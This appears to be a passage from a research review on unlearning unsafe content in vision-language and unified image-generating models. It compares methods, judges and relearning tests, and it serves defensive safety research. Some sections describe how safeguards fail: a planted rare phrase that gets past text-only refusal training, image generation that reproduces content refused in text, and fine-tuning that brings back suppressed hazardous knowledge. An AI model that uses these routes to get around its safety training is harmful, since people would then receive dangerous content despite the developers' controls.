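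$$\mathrm{IF}_b = -\,G_{\text{cross}}\,C^{-1}\,G_f^\top, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n_f}\,G_f^\top G_f + \lambda I, \qquad S_b = \sum_{i,j}\big|\mathrm{IF}_b[i,j]\big|$$

where $n_f$ is the number of forget examples and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that makes it possible to invert $C$. The formula comes from influence functions, which estimate how training on one example changes the model's loss on another. CrossInf then applies the usual unlearning loss to the highest-scoring blocks and leaves the rest unchanged.

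The score uses the sizes of the gradients but not their directions, and the last step also removes the sign. It can therefore identify blocks where both kinds of example produce large gradients, but it can't show whether a change that suppresses unsafe answers to pictures would make unsafe answers to text less or more likely.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports that after unlearning on pictures, CrossInf lowered the ASR on text from 13.9% to 1.4%, as measured by the classifier. The phrase check gives a very different result.

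| Blocks trained in LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR on text, classifier | ASR on text, phrase check |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary unlearning) | 13.9% | 40.3% |
| Top 50% (CrossInf) | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Top 30% | 5.6% | 47.2% |
| Top 10% | 1.4% | 61.1% |

The fall from 13.9% to 1.4% means that unsafe answers dropped from ten to one out of 72 requests. The researchers also chose the share of blocks that gave the best results for each model, which makes a good result more likely by chance. Transfer got slightly worse when measured by the phrase check.

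The phrase check and the classifier can disagree about an answer and both be right. When asked how to build a bomb, the model replied that it didn't know but that the user could find out on the internet, then repeated the exchange seven times. It answered another request by repeating the question. The phrase check counts these responses as successful attacks because they contain no standard refusal, while the classifier counts them as safe because they contain no dangerous information. The classifier's label is more sensible here, but a model that only repeats itself has not learned to refuse.

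IDEFICS improved on both measures, but only slightly on the phrase check, where it fell from 31.9% to 27.8%. Its accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 11.5% after ordinary unlearning to 31.7%, above the original model's 23.7%. InstructBLIP had little room to improve.

### What automatic judges miss

The drop to 1.4% depends on a classifier that misses many unsafe answers. Balaji and colleagues asked three people to label answers without knowing which model had written them, and compared their labels with the two automatic measures on 175 answers.

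| Automatic measure | Share of flagged answers that people judged unsafe | Share of unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | 69% | 28% |
| Classifier | 90% | 49% |

The classifier missed 74% of the unsafe answers from models that had undergone unlearning. The researchers think this is because these models often comply only partly, which is harder to detect. If the same rate applied to CrossInf on LLaVA, one flagged answer would mean there were about four unsafe ones, or 5% to 6% of the 72. This estimate is rough because the 74% covers several models and tests.

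When people labeled the responses, unlearning still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 36 percentage points. However, they were told to label nonsense as safe, so their labels don't show whether the models still gave useful answers.

Other studies have had similar problems with automatic judges. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) noticed that both kinds of automatic check sometimes labelled harmless answers as harmful, so they also used human volunteers. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge thousands of answers, then repeated this with a related model with 235 billion. The share judged unsafe rose from 23.3% with the smaller model to 31.2% with the larger one. The two models gave similar rates for written instructions and other texts (21.7% and 22.2%) but differed more on edited pictures (36.0% and 42.3%).

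A difference of a few percentage points between two unlearning methods may therefore come from the judge.

### Pictures or captions in the forget set

If unlearning from text carries over well to pictures, a developer could replace the pictures in a forget set with captions. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning from captions and from pictures on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Words Before Pixels*. They took unsafe examples from VLGuard and used Qwen3-VL-8B to write a one-sentence caption for each picture. They ran NPO with a retain loss on 341 examples, using either the picture and question, the caption and question, or the picture alone.

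They tested the resulting models on VLGuard's images and counted how often each model refused or gave an irrelevant answer. A high rate of these responses is good for unsafe requests but bad for harmless ones. They also measured how often the models' answers to harmless questions matched a reference answer.

| Form of the 341 forget examples | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly | Harmless questions refused or answered irrelevantly | Harmless answers that match the reference |
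|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 28.7% | 10.6% | 66.3% |
| Picture and question | 32.6% | 19.0% | 65.4% |
| Picture alone | 35.5% | 21.5% | 63.3% |
| Caption and question | 47.6% | 23.5% | 65.2% |

Unlearning with captions produced the strongest forgetting, even though the test used pictures. Unlearning with pictures alone worked poorly, but that result is less informative because the model was trained to forget a description of the picture rather than the unsafe answer.

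With 1,000 examples, training on captions raised the share for unsafe requests to 58.8%, compared with 35.3% for training on pictures and questions. But harmless answers matched the reference less often after training on captions (58.4% compared with 65.4%). Yao and colleagues conclude that training on text alone weakens visual grounding, the model's ability to base its answers on what the picture shows. This fits the figures, although the team did not test grounding separately. In a later experiment that also used captions for the retain set, harmless answers matched the reference more often after training on captions (68.2%) than after training on pictures (61.2%). The loss may therefore also depend on the form of the retain set.

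Unlearning in text transferred much less well here than in the earlier studies, since the model still gave relevant answers to about four in ten unsafe requests. One likely reason is that both Chakraborty et al. and Balaji et al. also trained their models to refuse, whereas NPO only makes the unsafe answer less likely. Relevant answers are also not always harmful, so counting them makes unlearning look less successful than the ASR would.

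Yao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on memes about COVID-19, which the model had to classify as not harmful, somewhat harmful or very harmful. After unlearning with 250 examples in a single form, LLaVA still correctly classified 71% to 81% of the memes it was meant to forget. With 250 examples in each of the three forms, accuracy fell to 0.7%. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the model had probably learned to avoid the correct label.

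### Choosing a form for each example

Mixtures of pictures and captions worked better than either form alone, so Yao and colleagues developed a method, ModRoute, that chooses a form for each example. For every example in a group, it calculates how strongly the loss depends on the picture:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{|v_i|}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial v_{i,k}}\right|$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $v_{i,k}$ is one of the $|v_i|$ numbers that make up its picture. A large $G_i$ means small changes to the picture would change the loss a lot. ModRoute replaces the pictures that have the highest $G_i$ with captions and keeps the others. It does the same for the retain set and repeats the calculation as training continues.

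The researchers remove the pictures that affect the loss most. They argue that these examples put the most pressure on the way the model processes pictures, and that a caption can convey what to forget without that side effect. Their tests support this choice, since the overall score fell from 0.847 to 0.664 when they replaced the half with the lowest values instead.

That score combines the three measures:

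$$\text{score} = 0.6\,F + 0.2\,S + 0.2\,(1-H)$$

$F$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses or answers irrelevantly, $H$ is the same share for harmless questions, and $S$ is the share of harmless answers that match the reference.

| Training examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reported score | Mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All with pictures | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| All with captions | 0.575 | 0.570 |
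| Half with captions, chosen at random | 0.581 | 0.563 |
| Half with captions, chosen by ModRoute | 0.847 | 0.814 |
| Three quarters with captions, chosen at random | 0.826 | 0.693 |
| Three quarters with captions, chosen by ModRoute | 0.827 | 0.821 |

The best random mix came close to ModRoute in the reported run but was much worse on average. Its scores varied widely, and with only five runs, the difference at three quarters could still be due to chance. ModRoute was clearly better at one half. Its main advantage may be that it finds a good mix more reliably than random selection does.

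The score penalizes the loss of harmless abilities too little. A model that refuses everything gets 0.6, because $F$ and $H$ are both 1 and $S$ is close to 0. That is higher than the table's scores for training with only pictures or only captions. InternVL3-8B came close to this in practice, scoring 0.598 after unlearning with pictures even though it failed almost every harmless question.

With its best score, ModRoute made LLaVA refuse or give irrelevant answers to 97.6% of unsafe requests, but its precision was poor, as LLaVA did the same for 30.5% of harmless questions, up from 10.6% before unlearning. The training settings may also explain the weak results with pictures. Chen, Yao and colleagues had made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse or give irrelevant answers to 97.5% of unsafe requests using NPO with an added fine-tuning loss on pictures and questions from the same dataset. The two studies worded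 the questions differently and used different judges, but the results clearly depend on more than the form of the data.

A newer model did far better.

| Qwen3-VL-4B, VLGuard | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly | Harmless questions refused or answered irrelevantly |
|---|---|---|
| All with pictures | 65.1% | 1.1% |
| All with captions | 89.9% | 1.4% |
| Half with captions, chosen at random | 95.7% | 1.8% |
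| Half with captions, chosen by ModRoute | 97.8% | 2.3% |

Captions again led to stronger forgetting, this time with hardly any harm to the answers tested. Choosing examples with ModRoute added only two percentage points over a random mix. VLGuard's harmless questions don't specifically test topics close to the forget set, so knowledge holes could remain.

Captions are less suitable when words can't describe what the model should forget. Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA on the faces of invented people, then tried to make it forget facts about some of them. Unlearning with pictures cut its recall of those facts from 90% to 68%, and unlearning with captions cut it to 65%. When ModRoute replaced a quarter of the pictures, recall fell to 30%, but recall of facts about the other people also fell, from 93% to 65%. In the cupboard photo, a caption could name the bleach and the ammonia only if the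 captioning model read the labels.

### Models that also produce pictures

All these models answer only in text, so changing what the language model writes affects everything a user can get from them. Unified models both read and produce images, and a text safeguard may not change the images they produce.

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) show that multimodal models can draw things from memory that they can't describe accurately. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 draw nine well-known film posters and, separately, describe them in writing. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed about 45%. The written errors included characters who do not appear on the posters.

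The same gap appeared in two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, after they were trained to draw 600 invented people by name. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories most of the time, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about these features. Training had changed only the language model, so the knowledge must have been in its weights, in a form it could use to draw but not to answer questions in text.

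The researchers then tested the implications for safety, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They taught Janus-Pro to connect such pictures with a very rare expression, then trained it in text to refuse requests for the pictures. The trained models refused 89% of plainly worded requests but only 24% of those that used the rare expression, and all of the latter refusals came from one of three training runs. The models could still draw feet when the researchers made them start a picture directly, without first choosing whether to refuse.

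This experiment used refusal training, not an attempt to remove knowledge, and the researchers had planted the rare expression themselves. It shows that a model trained to refuse something in text can still draw it, but not how often this happens with real unsafe content. Aerni and colleagues warn that unlearning aimed only at text could leave the same gap. No unlearning study discussed here has tested this by asking a unified model to draw what it was supposed to forget.

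Refusals are a particularly weak safeguard for pictures because many unified models have no opportunity to refuse. Janus-Pro's standard drawing mode inserts a marker that starts the picture, so the model can't write a refusal. Peng and colleagues found that the open unified models they tested refused none of the unsafe requests for pictures. Between 15% and 22% of the requests led to a picture that was unsafe in context. The share may have been this low partly because the models' drawing skills are limited.

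Adding the ability to generate images can also weaken a model's safety in text. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the harmful text requests. The rate was higher for three unified models built on it, at 9.7% for Show-o2, 25.7% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for Bagel. Part of the change appeared in the first word of the answer, where refusal words had a combined probability of 94% in the original model, 17% in Tar-7B and almost zero in Bagel.

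A developer who unlearns unsafe content in a text model and later adds image generation would therefore have to test the text answers again. The images need their own tests, and probably their own forget set, because a model that no longer writes unsafe instructions for mixing household products might still draw the steps. If the model can't refuse when generating images, unlearning would have to change the images themselves.

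## Is the unsafe content erased or only suppressed?

In most cases, unlearning has probably only suppressed the unsafe content. A model that no longer explains how to make a poisonous gas may have lost the relevant chemistry, or it may still know it but no longer use it for that kind of question. The attack success rate (ASR) is the same either way, so the 0% that RMU and SPAR both reached on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the experiments by You and colleagues does not by itself show what remains in the weights.

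Barez and colleagues argue that current methods typically mask a capability while leaving most of its underlying patterns intact. They cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the model's internal vectors when the model detects harmful text. If that is right, the model must still be able to recognise the subject it was meant to forget.

### What would count as evidence

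Researchers can check whether a fact was erased by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal vectors. If the classifier can recover the fact, the model still contains it. Failure to recover it is weaker evidence that it was erased, because the model may store the fact in a form the classifier can't detect.

Researchers can also run a relearning test, in which they train the model again on a little of the forgotten material and measure how fast the rest returns. Any model can learn new material, so the speed means little without a comparison to a model that had never been trained on the material.

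The easiest check for suppressed content is to ask for the same information in another way. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish behavioural forgetting, where the model fails a fixed set of questions, from inaccessibility, where nobody can get the information by any of a stated set of methods. They propose three levels of testing: the original questions, the same questions in other forms or languages, and deliberate attempts to recover the information. A model that passes all three might still hold the information, but each level it passes makes that less likely.

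They tested the middle level on text-only models, using TOFU's data about invented authors, translated into several languages. They made the models unlearn the authors in one language, then asked about those authors in another. A model passes TOFU's test if its answers are hard to tell apart from those of a model that never saw the authors, defined as a p-value above 0.1.

| Llama 3 8B, language of the questions | p-value after unlearning in English | p-value after unlearning in Hindi |
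|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| Italian | 0.249 | below 0.001 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except Hindi in its own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only there.

A failed test doesn't prove that the model still knows the facts, because a badly damaged model also answers differently from one that never saw them. For instance, the model unlearned with gradient ascent failed the test in English, but its usefulness score was zero. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's usefulness score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so some of the Hindi failure may be due to damage. But Lizzo and Heck also found a part of the weights that the languages share and smaller parts specific to individual languages. Removing the shared part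 caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language's own part mainly affected that language.

So a developer who tests only in English can't assume the result holds in Hindi. The size of the gap for real chemistry is unknown, because a model learns chemistry from many documents, while the researchers had only just taught the model about the invented authors.

### Same answers, different weights

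Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data can mislead if the comparison covers only the models' answers.

Researchers trained a small text model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a comparison model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the comparison model's word probabilities in both languages until the two almost matched. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. The same thing happened when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

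The difference must therefore lie in the bilingual model's starting weights. The strict definition of unlearning, which compares whole models, would detect this difference, but TOFU's test would not.

Comparing answers is still useful for detecting over-removal. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma4-E4B, a recent vision-language model, private facts about invented people and then tried to remove some of them. Gradient difference lowered recall of those facts from pictures to 0%, matching a model that had never learned them. But the unlearned model scored 0.01 out of 10 for understanding the same people's pictures, compared with 7.2 for the model that had never learned the facts.

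### Relearning tests on vision-language models

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that fine-tuning may bring back forgotten information and that multimodal unlearning is far less studied than text-only unlearning. Of the two defence papers that ran relearning tests on vision-language models, one removed the ability to recognise people and the other removed a habit of describing objects that aren't in the picture, so neither tested whether unsafe content returns after removal.

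Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a model to stop recognising a person in photos but still answer written questions about that person. Earlier research suggested that the image encoder and connecting module identify who is in a picture, and that the language model then supplies the facts. Their method, VKD, therefore leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the other two parts:

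$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\|f-t\|^2$$

$L_{\text{output}}$ makes correct answers about the target's photos less likely while preserving written answers about the target and all answers about other people. The second term keeps the visual information about other people close to the original. In it, $f$ is the connecting module's output for a photo of someone else, and $t$ is its output before unlearning. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.3. They also removed some neurons in the encoder and trained only the weights most tied to the target.

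For the relearning test, the unlearned models were trained for five passes over part of the forgotten image data. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people's photos. MMUnlearner and MANU are earlier methods.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the forgetting undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | 29.1% | 37.4% | 50% |
| MANU | 38.6% | 42.9% | 60% |
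| VKD | 29.3% | 30.6% | 8% |

The last column is based on an assumed accuracy of 45.8% before unlearning, the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the paper's main experiment. Wang and colleagues don't name the model used for relearning. The scores on photos fit LLaVA, but the scores on written questions fit less well.

VKD clearly held up better than the other two under the same training. It is less certain that VKD erased anything, because the test had no comparison model that had never seen these people. A flat score could mean thorough forgetting, but weak relearning or an encoder too damaged to tell faces apart would also produce one.

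The method also keeps the kind of knowledge that a safety developer would want to remove. If applied to the cupboard photo, it might stop the model from recognising the bleach, but a user who typed the product names could still get the recipe. Content that reappears in another form is also a problem of cross-modal transfer.

### Making the forgetting harder to undo

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, suspected that standard unlearning leaves a model at a point where a small change to the weights brings the old behaviour back. Their method, SARE, trains against the worst such change:

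$$\min_\theta\Big[\lambda_1\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L_{\text{neg}}(\theta+\varepsilon) + L_{\text{pos}}(\theta)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{sent}}(\theta)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{neg}}$ is high when the model is likely to mention absent objects. The other two losses preserve correct descriptions and fluent sentences. At each step, SARE moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that would most revive the unwanted text:

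$$\varepsilon \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{neg}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{neg}}\|}$$

There, it calculates how to suppress the text, then applies that correction to the original weights. Each step took only 7% longer than with EFUF, the standard method the researchers compared it with.

| Captions that mention absent objects | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning | After ordinary fine-tuning |
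|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4% | 34.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6% | 43.6% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |

On LLaVA, relearning undid almost all of EFUF's effect but hardly any of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, it undid about a quarter of SARE's effect. The last column is more worrying for developers because its results come from further training on the model's ordinary data. A company that adapts an unlearned model to a new task could reverse the unlearning without meaning to.

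The automatic measure may exaggerate the rebound. When people judged LLaVA's captions, the rate after EFUF rose from 24% to 29%, still well below the original 42%. Fang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how sensitive the weights were, because this takes too much computing on models this large, so the results support the method more than the explanation.

### Rebuilding what the model has lost

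Even completely erasing a fact might not remove a capability that draws on many facts and skills. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one way to make a dangerous chemical may derive another from the chemistry it retains. They therefore suggest that developers test what the model can produce by combining its remaining knowledge, as well as whether it repeats the removed text.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a high-school chemistry course, which contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing every source of those formulas would therefore mean removing the course. The user may also supply the missing information in the request and ask the model to reason about it.

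Neither paper measured how often models rebuild a capability after unlearning. The argument probably matters little for LLaVA-1.5, which reasons poorly, and much more for current models that can solve hard problems from first principles. Turning a formula into a finished weapon also takes much more work, but the gas-in-the-cupboard example requires only one short inference.

### Depth against precision

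If a model can reach a dangerous fact in several ways, the developer has to prevent all of them. In the cupboard photo example, the developer would have to remove the warnings and first-aid advice as well as the recipe.

Deeper removal in this sense necessarily removes some harmless knowledge too. When the goal is instead to make a given removal harder to reverse, how much is lost depends on the method. SARE resisted relearning better than EFUF on LLaVA-1.5-7B and also scored slightly higher on POPE.

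Gu and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten facts from Gemma4-E4B through several kinds of questioning, without further training, and tested the model's general ability on two benchmarks. For refusal training, they used PO with "I don't know" answers. The other three methods train the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the researchers have weakened the private facts.

| Gemma4-E4B | Average success in recovering facts | General ability |
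|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 46.5 |
| UNDIAL | 36.5% | 42.3 |
| ASU | 25.9% | 38.3 |
| FPD (their method) | 10.1% | 39.8 |
| Refusal training | 8.8% | 35.1 |

Refusal training protected the facts best but did the most general damage. Gu and colleagues attribute this to refusals being unlikely under the original model, so training has to change the model more to produce them. FPD instead switches off the strongest signals that pictures or names trigger in the layers thought to store facts, then trains on the resulting answers. It beat ASU on both measures, so the trade-off can be improved. Every method still lost some general ability, even though the facts were about invented people and nothing else in the model depends on them. Knowledge of bleach and ammonia would be harder to isolate because other knowledge is connected to it.

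### Open and closed weights

One reply is that suppression is good enough. Cooper and colleagues observe that people who ask for unlearning often care mainly about what a model produces. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send requests, outsiders can't retrain it, so a relearning test is a poor measure of the actual risk. The company can also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

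This reply still works only if the suppression holds when users change the language, wording or picture. It also fails if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. Barez and colleagues point out that even training on small amounts of harmless, unrelated data can bring hazardous knowledge back.

Erasure matters far more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further and users can remove any filter the developer adds. Most of the models in the unlearning experiments, including LLaVA-1.5, are open, so good scores for suppressing unsafe answers are weaker evidence of safety than they would be for closed models.

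### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests a remedy, because it started from random weights and never held the hidden skill. The developer first unlearns the unwanted capability in the usual way, then trains a new model from scratch to copy the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary text, which is called distillation. The new model learns the behavior present in those outputs, but not most of the suppressed capability. In some of the Korean and arithmetic tests, it relearned the capability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

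Training a new model is expensive, so they also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ only noise remains. A higher $\alpha$ slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

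The result was weaker on the WMDP questions. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B relearn more slowly but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between relearning speed and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

Distillation also can't correct imprecise unlearning. The new model copies the unlearned one, so it would probably inherit that model's needless refusals and knowledge holes. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already damaged addition and subtraction, and distilling after RMU gave less protection than distilling after a method that had better preserved those skills.

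Lee and colleagues tested only text models, and Korean is far easier to separate from English than a recipe for toxic gas is from a warning about it. If the unlearned model still warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, the new model trained to imitate it will learn that warning too.

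## Does changing fewer parts of the model make removal more precise?

Changing fewer parts of the model makes removal more precise only if the unwanted content is in parts that harmless abilities don't depend on. In one test, researchers ran gradient ascent on just the image encoder and connecting module of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the model's accuracy on photos of people whose information should have been kept fell by half. Running it on the whole model hardly changed that accuracy. Methods that choose more carefully what to change have done better, but most of their tests involved people or objects rather than unsafe content.

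If a model stored recipes for poison in a few thousand weights that did nothing else, a developer could alter those weights and leave every other answer unchanged. SPAR and CrossInf rely on versions of this idea. SPAR shields ordinary patterns from the forget loss, and CrossInf trains only selected blocks of the language model.

### How much of the model to change

In *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) aimed, as with their earlier method, VKD, to make a model stop recognising certain people in photos but still answer written questions about them. They taught LLaVA-1.5-7B about invented people, then tried to make it forget the faces of 5% of them. They again trained only the visual parts (the image encoder and the connecting module).

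The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions about photos that the model answered correctly.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | People to forget | People to remember | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent, whole model | 43.2% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Gradient ascent, visual parts only | 21.6% | 22.8% | 21.2% |
| Their method, connecting module only | 34.8% | 42.1% | 45.5% |
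| Their method, visual parts | 29.6% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Their method, language model as well | 28.7% | 41.9% | 44.6% |

Gradient ascent on the whole model removed almost nothing, but applying it only to the visual parts damaged recognition of the targets and of everyone else about equally. Wang and colleagues think this happens because all the changes are then made to the layers that every picture passes through.

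Their own method also worked best when it trained an intermediate amount of the model. Training only the connecting module removed less of the targeted content and damaged more of what they wanted to keep. Training the language model as well removed slightly more, but it lowered accuracy on written questions about the people the model was supposed to remember from 37.5% to 34.1%. Those answers cannot change when the language model is fixed.

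The researchers also doubt that visual knowledge sits in a small set of neurons. They write that it spreads over many layers and channels, so pruning (deleting selected neurons) disrupts everything else that uses them. They did not measure this. Their nearest evidence is that the pruning method MANU lowered LLaVA's accuracy on people it was supposed to remember from 54.0% to 25.8% on the CLEAR benchmark, the largest loss of any method tested. The loss was much smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy fell from 70.9% to 65.2%.

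### Directions that retained data does not use

Even if the same weights serve both unsafe and harmless content, a developer can limit how those weights change. A layer multiplies each incoming vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Harmless pictures produce vectors that vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A null-space constraint allows only changes to $W$ that act on the directions in which these vectors hardly vary.

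Wang, Niu and colleagues first run the retain set through the original model and collect the vectors that reach each layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. They then compute

$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$$

where $n$ is the number of vectors. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the retained data uses it. The researchers take the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and make them the rows of the LoRA matrix $A$. They freeze $A$ and train only $B$, so the layer's output becomes

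$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

For retained data $Ax$ is close to zero, so the output hardly changes, whatever training does to $B$.

The four-weight model from earlier shows what this gains. An unconstrained step against the poison recipe lowered its score by $2e$ and the pancake recipe's by $e$. Suppose the retain set contains the pancakes, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the planets, (0, 0, 0, 1). Removing the part of the step that lies along the pancakes leaves

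$$-e\,(0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5,\ 0)$$

The poison's score now falls by $1.5e$ and the pancakes' score stays the same. The score for bicycle repair instructions, which are not in the retain set, still falls by $0.5e$. Restoring the pancakes' score afterwards with a retain loss gives the same results, but the constraint holds at every step, so a strong forget loss can't outweigh it.

The constraint is far less useful when harm arises from a combination. In the spoiled-food example, the unsafe case was (1, 1), and the harmless cases were (1, 0) and (0, 1). A retain set with both harmless cases uses every available direction, so the constraint allows no update. The constraint can be less restrictive in a real network, where a later layer may have a feature that responds only to the combination.

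During training, one loss pushes a forgotten face's vector away from the original, and another pulls it towards the average vector of the people to remember. Without the second loss, accuracy on the people to remember fell from 38.8% to 31.5%. Two further losses keep the vectors and answers for the retained pictures as they were.

The null-space constraint improved results less. With all the losses in place, it raised accuracy on people the model should remember from 43.2% to 45.0% and lowered accuracy on those it should forget from 32.2% to 29.6%. Randomly chosen directions gave 43.6% and 32.4%, so the choice of directions seems to matter, although the paper doesn't report a range over repeated runs. *Unlearning without Forgetting* (2026) proposes a similar projection for models that detect objects in pictures.

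### Copying the content out and subtracting it

A vision-language model can seem to have forgotten facts it still stores if unlearning has only broken the link between pictures and text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *VL-Eraser* after using gradient ascent to make a model forget invented people. They asked the model about the same people in text alone and, in a separate test, restored the original module connecting pictures to text. They report that little of the apparent forgetting remained in either test, so the facts must still have been in the language model.

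Wang, Niu and colleagues would count this outcome as a success because they want the model to keep the written facts. But it isn't enough for unsafe content, since a user could still get that content by typing the question.

*VL-Eraser* therefore avoids pushing the model away from its answers. It first copies the unwanted content into LoRA matrices and then subtracts them from the model. The method has three steps:

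1. Run the retain set's pictures through the model and find the directions they do not use. This gives a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector.
2. Attach LoRA matrices to each feed-forward network, the part of a layer thought to store most facts. Train them on the forget set to imitate that network's output, using only the part of the input that $P$ lets through.
3. Subtract the result:

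$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W_{\text{LoRA}}\,P$$

$P$ maps the vector $h$ of a retained picture to almost zero, so the subtraction changes almost nothing. For a picture the model is meant to forget, $W_{\text{LoRA}}Ph$ should be close to $Wh$, so the two should nearly cancel.

The imitation loss does not guarantee this, because it uses cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = 1 - \cos\big(Wh,\ W_{\text{LoRA}}Ph\big)$$

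Cosine similarity ignores length. If the copy points in the right direction but is half as long as the original output, subtracting it leaves half of that output. If it is twice as long, subtracting it reverses the output. A second loss, the ordinary answer-prediction loss, may keep the lengths about right.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions about photos | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|
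| Before unlearning | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| MMUnlearner | 32.6% | 41.9% |
| *VL-Eraser* | 26.2% | 43.4% |
| *VL-Eraser* without the projection $P$ | 25.4% | 36.6% |

The projection preserved 6.8 points of accuracy on people the model should remember, but reduced forgetting by 0.8 points. Training took 465 seconds, compared with 8,163 for MMUnlearner, because the retain set only has to pass through the model once. The gap between *VL-Eraser* and the other methods was even wider on questions without a photo.

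*VL-Eraser* and the null-space method both used MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented and real people, but their scores are hard to compare because results for the same method vary between tests. With the same model and the same 5% of people to forget, MMUnlearner left accuracy on those people at 32.6% here, 31.2% in the tests by Wang, Niu and colleagues, and 44.9% in those by Garg and colleagues.

### Editing features while the model runs

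A single number inside a model usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, trained one on the second-to-last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder. It turns each vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers into a list $z$ of 65,536 features and then rebuilds the vector from them as $\hat x$:

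$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_1)+b_2\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The training loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises the total size of the features, which drives most of them to zero. Training used the roughly 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet and took 54 hours on one graphics processor. One of the resulting features responded to trains and another to violins.

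To remove a concept such as "bird", SAUCE compares each feature's average strength on pictures with and without birds. It picks the features with the largest difference and multiplies them by −0.5 whenever the model runs, so a strength of 4 becomes −2. The rest of the model then uses the edited vector. The model's weights don't change, so the developer, or anyone else who has the model files, can switch concepts on and off without retraining.

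The tests covered 60 concepts across objects, sports, colours, emotions and materials. For objects and sports, SAUCE kept the target out of LLaVA's descriptions 86.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for PO. Accuracy on other concepts of the same kind was 90.6% after SAUCE and 84.7% after PO. Li, Geng and colleagues don't report this accuracy for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the 9.4% error rate SAUCE caused.

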